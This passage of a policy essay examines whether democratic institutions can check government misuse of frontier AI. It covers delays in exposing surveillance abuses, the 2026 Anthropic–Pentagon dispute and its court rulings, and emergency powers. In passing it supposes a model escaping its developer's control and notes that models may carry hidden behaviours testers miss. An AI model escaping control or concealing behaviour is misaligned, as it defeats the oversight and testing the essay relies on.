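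The scale of the harm was very different, however. The FBI carried out about 2,370 COINTELPRO operations in 15 years, whereas the authorities in southern Xinjiang sent 15,683 people to camps after about a week of computer-generated alerts. Nothing in the table was on that scale. American agencies could seriously harm people they disliked, but they couldn't lock them up in those numbers without courts and newspapers noticing.

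Exposure alone doesn't explain the difference. Leaked documents about the Xinjiang camps reached the public within three years of the crackdown, faster than in most of the democratic cases. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated, and no Chinese court or opposition party could challenge the government. In the United States, Snowden's documents helped people win a lawsuit and change the law. In Poland, voters removed the governing party, and its opponents could then open the files.

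Reforms often fail to last, though. In 2001 President Bush ordered surveillance without the court approval that the 1978 law required, and after the press revealed some of it, Congress legalised much of it. The filtering tools bypassed the 2024 law within months. The evidence suggests that democratic agencies can behave badly in secret, but that their victims have a much better chance of stopping them afterwards than victims of authoritarian agencies do.

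Foreigners benefit much less than Americans from American surveillance reforms, so they have less reason to be reassured by them. A warrant requirement for Section 702 searches would protect Americans but none of the 349,823 foreign targets. Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* (2026) points out that Anthropic's disputed limit on surveillance also covered only Americans.

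### Programmes that nobody has discovered

The table can include only programmes that somebody exposed, so it gives a minimum for how much abuse took place. It also makes exposure look faster than it is, because a programme that began in 2016 can't yet have come out after 30 years of secrecy. The recent cases were hidden for shorter periods than the old ones, but for this reason that may not mean democracies have become more open.

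Suppose a country starts two secret programmes every year from 2000, and one becomes public after 5 years and the other after 30. By the end of 2026, the public would know of 22 programmes, all discovered after 5 years. The true average time to discovery would be 17.5 years, but nobody could work that out from the known cases.

Some abuses can't be counted even in retrospect because the records are poor. According to The Nation's *The FBI Is Back to Its Old Habits*, for nearly a decade after Section 702 surveillance began, the FBI didn't record how many searches it ran for information about Americans. The lack of known abuses in those years may only reflect the missing records.

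The same problem affects autocracies, probably more severely, because journalists there take greater risks and courts rarely force officials to release documents. A simple count of known scandals would therefore make open countries look worse than they are. But a democracy may still have serious secret programmes even if none has come to light lately.

### Are these delays tolerable for frontier AI?

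If a government began to misuse frontier AI in December 2026 and the median delays applied, the public would get proof in 2035 and a reform would follow in 2041. ChatGPT came out only four years ago. Leading companies now replace their best models within months, so the government would have gone through many generations of AI before anyone outside knew about the first abuse.

Past delays were tolerable for democracy, though not for many of the victims, because the programmes left elections, courts and newspapers working well enough to respond. A government that used AI to rig elections or cripple the opposition could destroy those checks before anyone exposed what it was doing. Even a two-year delay, the shortest in the table, might then be too long.

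Abuses can be found much sooner if officials have to keep records and somebody independent checks them. Justice Department overseers learned of the FBI's first filtering tool about four months after the 2024 law took effect, and the department had shut it down by early 2025. Computers can record every request made to an AI model, so auditors could in principle find misuse within days. But the FBI's filtering tools ran searches outside the normal records, and a government could likewise avoid the records by using a copy of a model that its auditors didn't know about.

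## Can courts and legislatures limit how a democratic government uses frontier AI?

American surveillance programmes have usually reached the courts only after years of secrecy, but in 2026 the US government argued in public with one of its suppliers about how it could use frontier AI. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allows, and Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses. Anthropic says the government's response has cost it billions of dollars in business ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

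### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

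In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each refusal. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable. He thought the country might need such weapons one day.

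Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court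 has decided whether the Act can force a company to remove a model's limits.

### Who should set the limits?

The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as already illegal. It also argued that an elected government, not a vendor, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

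This argument is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and a company that chooses which lawful uses to allow has some power over military policy. The department also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he did not object to this use of Claude.

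A promise to stay within the law rules out only what the law prohibits. Congress has not banned autonomous weapons. The main limit on them is a Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012, that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Surveillance law also gives agencies wide discretion.

### Buying personal data without a warrant

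The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), it has also covered phone calls and other things that people reasonably expect to stay private. The government usually needs a warrant to search any of these, and a judge must find probable cause before issuing one.

The Fourth Amendment's protection weakens when people share information with a company. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that the amendment doesn't cover a customer's bank records or the phone numbers he dials, because he has given them to a business. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling five to four that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of location records from a phone company. Investigators in that case had obtained 12,898 location points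 for one man's phone without a warrant.

*Carpenter* was about records the government had forced a company to hand over. Data brokers sell similar information, much of it collected by phone apps, to anyone who pays. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office in 2021 that it didn't think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on that question. A federal privacy law stops phone companies from voluntarily giving the government their customers' records, but it doesn't cover most brokers. An agency can therefore buy information from a broker that it would need a court's permission to demand from a phone company.

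This gap used to matter less because reading the data took so much work. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case on GPS tracking that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical."

Amodei argues that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst needs four hours to turn purchased records into a profile of one person. Profiling a million people would take 2,000 analysts a year and cost $200 million at $100,000 per analyst. If a model could write each profile for a dollar, the total would be $1 million.

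The department may be right that mass surveillance is already illegal, depending on what the term means. Recording everyone's phone calls without warrants would be illegal, but buying location and browsing data on millions of Americans and using a model to combine them may not be. The department could therefore do much of what Anthropic fears while obeying the law. Defence intelligence agencies do have rules on collecting information about Americans, but the executive branch wrote them and can change them.

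### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, less than a month after they began, and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

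| Question | California, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A 2010 law on sabotage of national security systems | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Who must pose the risk? | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes, because the need for speed justified later notice |
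| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2018 law is broader than the 2010 one. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the earlier law. But the judges disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin relied on a memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that it hadn't caused the exclusion.

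The courts also disagreed about the technical risk. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't reach or change a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version. The appeals court answered that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. The point is fair because testers can miss a hidden behaviour, but it applies to every AI company. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

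Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

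Neither ruling limits what the government may do with AI. Lin stressed that the department could choose another supplier, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. No judge had to decide whether an agency may use a model to combine purchased data on millions of people.

### Deference on national security

Judges often give the executive extra leeway on national security, because officials have secret information and expertise that courts lack. The appeals court gave the executive a great deal of leeway in this case. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority, two Trump appointees,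 held that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks. They also let Hegseth make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented mainly over the meaning of the 2018 law. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it covered deliberate deception, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially labeled a security threat.

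Lin accepted that the government deserves deference but did not defer in this case, because the government had no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. At one hearing she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the right to free speech. The government's lawyer wouldn't give a yes or no answer.

The majority's approach is especially risky for AI. Nobody can fully predict how a frontier model will behave, so a secretary can find some risk in any company's product. If courts also ignore motive and leave the balancing to the secretary, he has wide freedom to decide which companies to exclude. His power is not quite unlimited, though, because the court did review his evidence and the constitutional claims.

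### What Congress has done

Congress could settle much of this by passing clearer laws, but mostly has not. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. In a defence law that December, Congress did declare that AI should not compromise human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the provision is only a statement of policy and covers a single, rare kind of decision.

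Congress has also neglected the oversight powers it already has. The 2010 law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he sent six identical notices with no such discussion. Congress did not ask for more, and the omission came to light only because the company sued.

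### The National Security Agency's request

The government can also try to influence AI companies without giving an order. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had told officials about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

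The agency had a good reason to ask for caution, since publishing a weakness could help attackers before anyone fixed it. But the agency also breaks foreign codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing discoveries carefully without slowing research, because they may not stay inside one country or a few labs.

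A request is harder to check than an order, because a company that agrees has no order to appeal. The National Security Agency is also part of the department that excluded Anthropic, so the company may worry about the consequences of refusing. No pause was announced, which suggests that the company still had some freedom to say no.

### Could a Chinese company have done the same?

Under China's National Intelligence Law, anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days in detention or a criminal charge. The law lets people report officials who abuse their powers, but only to other state bodies. Chinese citizens and companies can sue the government over many ordinary decisions, but not over acts of state in areas such as national defence. In 2017 China's top judge publicly denounced judicial independence as a false Western ideal.

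The businessman Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020. Within two weeks, the authorities halted the stock market listing of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest listing in history. They cited changes in regulation, and some of their concerns about Ant's lending were reasonable. Ma then stayed out of public view for about three months, and Ant publicly promised to comply. Chinese companies may sometimes resist the state in private, but outsiders have no good way of knowing.

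The American government behaved similarly towards Anthropic. It threatened to compel the company's help and, in Lin's view, punished it for criticism. But Anthropic was better able to fight back. It kept criticising the government, won a court order within a month and continued to work with civilian agencies. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did 149 former judges. This is good evidence that an American company can refuse a government demand and survive, although Anthropic has so far lost its place in the military's supply chain.

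Anthropic's case is much weaker evidence that courts would protect the public from misuse of frontier AI. Anthropic could sue quickly because Trump and Hegseth had announced their actions on social media and it could afford the lawyers. If the government bought people's data and used AI to write profiles of them, they would probably never find out. Anthropic couldn't warn them, since it can't see what the department asks Claude to do. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their messages.

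## What happens to limits on power when a democracy declares an emergency?

In the Anthropic case, judges in Washington were reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. A government that declares an emergency has even more freedom to act, because the law then lets it bypass some of the usual limits on its power. A president who thought frontier AI was vital to national survival could use emergency powers to take control of it.

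### How emergency powers work

About 90 percent of national constitutions have rules for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. These rules set out who can declare an emergency, on what grounds, and what the government may do afterwards. Usually the president or cabinet declares the emergency, and many constitutions require parliament to approve the declaration. The government may then be able to ban protests, censor the press, take over private property or rule by decree. Some constitutions also let it dissolve parliament. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2016.

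An emergency ends when the government lifts it, a deadline passes, parliament votes against it or a court strikes it down. None of these is certain to happen once the threat has gone. Leaders enjoy the extra powers, and legislators fear the blame if they vote to end an emergency just before another attack. Agencies also hire staff and build systems that depend on the new powers. Even deadlines often fail to end these powers. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War and has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog.

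### Can law bind a government in an emergency?

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued that democracies sometimes need to concentrate power temporarily to survive, but should limit that power with rules. For example, the person who will use the powers shouldn't be the one who decides that an emergency exists, and no emergency measure should become permanent.

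In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a timetable for limiting emergency powers. A president could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then need approval from a majority of the legislature, and renewal every two months by majorities of 60, 70 and then 80 percent, so a fairly small minority could eventually end it.

Turkey's President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, and parliament kept extending it for two years. His party and its nationalist allies held about 65 percent of the seats. Under Ackerman's timetable, they would have needed opposition votes to extend the emergency beyond about four months.

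The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought rules limiting emergency powers could not work. He argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that nobody can list in advance what every threat will look like or what defeating it will take. He concluded that real power belongs to whoever decides that normal law no longer applies. Schmitt later joined the Nazi Party, but his argument doesn't depend on his politics.

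Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legislatures and courts know too little and act too slowly in a crisis, so they end up giving the executive most of what it wants. They don't think this leads to dictatorship, because presidents still need public support and have to face elections. If they are right, a carefully written emergency law for AI would achieve little. The public would have to rely on political pressure, which works only if people know what the government is doing.

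### Do emergencies damage democracy?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if, for example, 4 in 100 democracies started to decline in a normal year, about 7 in 100 would in a year with an emergency.

The exact figure is uncertain. Lührmann and Rooney put the increase at 59 percent in *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the earlier version of the study. They explained in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that they accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, but had only 54 cases of substantial decline in V-Dem's data.

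The decline may also be part of the reason for the emergency, since a leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare one to make that easier. A third factor, such as an economic crisis, could also cause both. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil when the economy is in crisis. Economic crises can also help authoritarian parties win elections, so some of these democracies might have declined even without an emergency.

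Bryan Rooney's *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which covers democracies since 1816, found that stronger emergency powers give leaders an incentive to provoke conflict abroad. Rooney tried to isolate cause and effect by using the specificity of a country's constitution to predict the strength of its emergency powers. This method assumes that the constitution's specificity gives leaders no other reason to start a conflict. That assumption is open to question, and the study concerns international conflict, not democratic decline, but it is some evidence that emergency powers change how leaders behave.

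Governments also break their own emergency rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or 13 percent, and found that autocracies were more likely to violate their constitutions. During the pandemic the pattern reversed. In *Covid and the Constitution* (2026), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more common among democracies, and that a better rule of law was associated with a higher risk. They also found more violations under constitutions with looser emergency rules, which fits badly with one possible explanation, that democracies had more rules to break. Good courts in normal times evidently don't guarantee that a government will obey the law in an emergency.

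V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) tracked how 144 countries responded to the pandemic from March 2020 to June 2021, whether or not they had declared an emergency. It recorded violations such as censorship, discrimination and emergency measures without a time limit. At their worst, 35 of the 69 democracies had moderate or major violations, compared with 66 of the 75 autocracies. The United States was among the moderate violators.

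The number of countries with major violations fell from 37 to 19 within a year, although another 42 still had moderate ones. Courts helped in some countries, such as Malawi, where they blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed parliament. But in El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele ignored three rulings against arbitrary arrests and later had the judges purged. A healthy democracy can survive an emergency, but emergencies give a leader who wants to escape its limits a good opportunity to do so.

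Giving the executive more emergency powers doesn't reliably make people safer. Between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions granted more of these powers, even after accounting for the number of people affected.

Studies that count only declared emergencies miss some of the ways governments get around limits on their power. The Israel Democracy Institute says the many presidential orders issued at the initiative of Narendra Modi's government in India amount to undeclared rule by decree.

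### Germany's Article 48

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president use armed force, suspend seven basic rights and, in practice, issue decrees in place of laws. Parliament could repeal these measures by a simple majority. It did so in July 1930, after Chancellor Heinrich Brüning used Article 48 to impose his budget. President Paul von Hindenburg responded by dissolving parliament, and the government then issued similar measures. In the election that followed, the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107.

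In 1932 Germany's parliament passed five laws, while President Hindenburg issued more than 60 emergency decrees. By the time Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germans were used to rule by decree. After a fire destroyed much of the parliament building the next month, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending free speech, free assembly and protection from arbitrary arrest. It stayed in force until 1945.

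Article 48 gave Hitler a legal way to arrest his opponents before he had full control of the state. Mass unemployment and a parliament too divided to support a stable government also helped bring the Nazis to power.

### The internment of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt let the army exclude anyone it chose from large parts of the country. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, and the government held most of them in camps. About two-thirds were American citizens. Congress supported the policy by making it a crime to disobey the army's orders.

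In December 1944, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave his home area. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the ruling would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official who claimed an urgent need. On the same day, the court ruled in another case that the government couldn't keep holding citizens it accepted as loyal.

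In 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction after researchers discovered that government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army's claims. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000. The Supreme Court disowned the Korematsu ruling in 2018, in a decision in which it also deferred to President Trump's national security reasons for a travel ban.

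American democracy survived the internment of Japanese Americans during World War II, and the government later admitted the mistake. But the victims waited more than 40 years for an apology, and the Supreme Court had accepted the army's claims without seeing the intelligence that contradicted them. Judges in an AI emergency could easily face the same problem.

### American powers after September 2001

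A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed a law allowing him to use force against those responsible. It had no end date, and later presidents relied on it to fight groups that had played no part in the attacks. Bush also declared a national emergency, which presidents renewed every year for more than two decades.

From January 2002 the US government held about 780 men at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, arguing that American courts had no authority there. The Supreme Court ruled in *Rasul v. Bush* (2004) that federal courts could hear the prisoners' cases, but Congress then took that power away from the courts. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Constitution entitled the prisoners to challenge their detention in federal court. Courts did restrain the president, but it took six years to settle the prisoners'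 right to a hearing. His successors kept the prison open, and it still held fifteen men in early 2025.

The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of a repressive state apparatus and by corrupting politics. The secret surveillance that began in 2001 fits this view because it continued under ordinary law long after the immediate crisis. A secret AI system built during an emergency could outlast the emergency in the same way.

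### South Korea's six hours of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on late-night television on 3 December 2024. The military then banned all political activity, including the work of parliament, and put the media under its control. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) describes how lawmakers broke through a blockade of armed soldiers and police to vote down martial law. They voted 190 to 0 less than three hours after the declaration, and Yoon's cabinet lifted martial law before dawn.

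The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year prison sentence. He has also appealed against a life sentence for rebellion.

Lawmakers could reverse martial law so quickly partly because the constitution requires the president to lift it if a majority of all members of parliament demands it. He also can't dissolve parliament, a power Hindenburg had and used. The opposition already had a majority, and 18 members of Yoon's own party voted with it.

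The rule would have been useless if lawmakers hadn't reached the chamber. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out, but many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Parliamentary staff barricaded doors with furniture, thousands of people gathered outside, and journalists broadcast the events live. South Koreans also remembered the military rule of the 1980s and could see no sign of an emergency.

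The case suggests that a clear law makes political resistance easier. The protesters had a specific rule to defend, and once parliament had voted, soldiers and officials knew that the president was legally obliged to back down. A less cautious army might still have stopped the vote, and Posner and Vermeule could point to the crowds and reluctant soldiers as evidence that politics limits leaders better than law does.

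### Emergency powers over AI companies and chips

American presidents have three main laws to choose from.

| Law | What the president must do first | What he could do about AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | Declare a national emergency | Activate special powers contained in other laws | The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Block foreign deals involving chips, data centres or AI companies | There must be a foreign interest in the property or deal |
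| Defense Production Act (1950) | Find that an order would promote national defence | Make companies accept government orders and put them first | It no longer includes a power to requisition property |

It is much harder for the US Congress to end a national emergency than for South Korea's legislature. Congress can end one only by passing a resolution that the president can veto, so ending one usually takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

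The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is best suited to keeping AI away from foreigners. President Biden used it in 2023 to order limits on American investment in Chinese AI. A president could also use it to stop foreign customers from renting American data centres. Most controls on chip exports rest on a permanent law from 2018, so they don't depend on an emergency declaration. Using the emergency law against an American company's domestic business would be much harder, although a president might argue that the law applies because foreign investors hold stakes in the company.

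The Defense Production Act is more useful for controlling American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president can make businesses accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. He could try to claim a large share of a company's computing power, which might leave too little for its other customers. But Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, so the Act gives him no clear authority to seize a company or its model weights. It is also unclear whether he could use the Act to make a company change its product, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic in February 2026.

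Presidents have wide freedom to decide what national defence requires. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration was using the Defense Production Act to support a gas pipeline, power lines and an oil refinery, several of them in places with close elections. These were financial incentives, not orders, but they show how broadly a president can interpret national defence. An interpretation that covers a pipeline would surely cover frontier AI.

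In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would allow orders under the Act only during declared emergencies and disasters. This would be a modest limit, since the president can declare a national emergency himself. The Act will soon need another renewal in any case, because a stopgap law keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

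### How courts have treated emergency claims

The Supreme Court has twice refused to let a president expand his economic powers in an emergency. In one case, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to seize them. The ruling is the closest precedent for seizing an AI company, and it favours the company unless Congress passes a law allowing the seizure.

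The second case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in February 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The court ruled six to three that the president's power under the act to "regulate" imports doesn't include a power to tax them.

Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, a rule that the executive needs clear permission from Congress to make major decisions. Reason (2026) reported that he wrote that emergency laws get no exception. That would be a strong argument against a president who claimed that an old economic law let him take over the AI industry. But FindLaw points out that not all of Roberts's reasoning on the doctrine had a majority, and *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*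 (The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that the doctrine now looks weaker.

The tariffs case also shows how much a president can do before he loses in court. Lower courts ruled against Trump but paused their decisions during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The government collected more than $200 billion from importers in the meantime. It can refund the money, but if it had spent those months copying model weights and using them in secret, no court could be sure of undoing that.

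### Would a race to superintelligence count as an emergency?

Some advocates of a democratic lead already describe the race for superintelligence as a matter of national survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would set up its own project to build it by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle such a dangerous technology. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. In January 2025 Trump promised to use emergency declarations to speed up the building of power plants for AI.

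A president could plausibly go further, saying that China was months from a decisive advantage and that only the government could keep the technology safe from spies. Much of his evidence would be secret, so Congress and the public would struggle to judge it. They also couldn't see for themselves how close a Chinese laboratory was to superintelligence, whereas South Koreans could look outside and see that nothing was wrong.

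A government AI project might not need an emergency declaration. Private companies did much of the work on the Manhattan Project under contract, and Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to cooperate similarly. Companies that depend on government contracts, export permits and electricity may feel they have little choice. A voluntary deal would be harder to challenge than an emergency order, since nobody involved would have a reason to sue.

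An AI emergency might also have no natural end. Most disasters pass, but a government could describe every new Chinese model as a fresh threat. A president could cite Anthropic's description of a contest with no finish line to justify renewing the emergency every year. Even victory might not end it, because a government with a monopoly on superintelligence could argue that sharing control again would be too dangerous.

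There are still good reasons to let a government act quickly. If a model escaped its developer's control or a thief was about to copy its weights, waiting for Congress could be disastrous. Letting a president stop a model is much less dangerous to democracy than letting him take it over and use it, although he could abuse that power to shut down a company that had criticised him. Congress could reduce that risk by letting him halt a training run for only two weeks and requiring Ackerman's rising majorities for any extension. It would have to pass such a law before the emergency, while legislators had time to debate it.

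## How often do democracies decline or break down?

An emergency helps an elected leader escape limits on their power, but many leaders do so without one. The argument for democratic control of frontier AI assumes that democracies will remain better holders than autocracies for as long as the technology gives them influence. A government that becomes an autocracy keeps its data centres, its legal powers over AI companies and any model weights it owns, so it matters how often democracies become autocracies.

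### The global picture

At the end of 2025 the world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, according to Nord and colleagues. The number of democracies has fallen slowly from a peak of 95 in 2016. Some countries are so close to the cut-off that the true number for 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The number of liberal democracies has fallen much faster, from 45 in 2009 to 31. The number of electoral democracies rose over the same period, partly because countries such as the United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy.

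V-Dem uses the term "autocratization" for a substantial, sustained decline in democratic quality, whether it starts in a democracy or an autocracy. It found that 44 countries were in such a decline in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, while only 18 were becoming more democratic. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have become autocracies. Freedom House, which uses a different method, recorded a twentieth consecutive year of falling global freedom in 2025.

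The size of the global decline depends on how researchers calculate the average. If countries with larger populations count for more, the world is back to its 1978 level of democracy, largely because of India. If every country counts equally, it is back to its 1995 level. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of the report's conclusions overstated. They point out that the average country's Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change.

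Global averages of democratic decline are of little use for assessing frontier AI, because only a few governments are likely to hold it. The United States is one of them, and its democracy score has had its largest one-year drop on record.

### Executive aggrandizement in the United States

In most declining democracies, the threat comes from the elected leader, although soldiers still overthrow some governments, as they did in Niger in 2023. Political scientists use the term executive aggrandizement when an elected leader weakens the bodies that limit executive power step by step, often by legal means. No single step has to end democracy, so opponents struggle to agree on when to resist. These leaders usually target the media and civil society first. Among the 44 declining countries, censorship has worsened in 32 and repression of civil society in 30, while about half the governments have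 undermined elections.

Nord and colleagues describe the democratic decline during President Trump's second term as the fastest in modern history. The American score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index was 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The drop in 2025 is the largest in one year since the American data begin in 1789. A similar decline took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia and about ten under Narendra Modi in India.

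Congress accounts for the largest part of the change. Its Republican majority largely stopped questioning the president, and the score for legislative limits on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in more than a century. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. Congress also said nothing when the Pentagon sent it incomplete notices about Anthropic.

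The administration also removed checks inside the executive branch. It fired the independent inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse, at at least 17 agencies. It removed senior officials at the Justice Department, the FBI and the Defense Department whom it considered disloyal.

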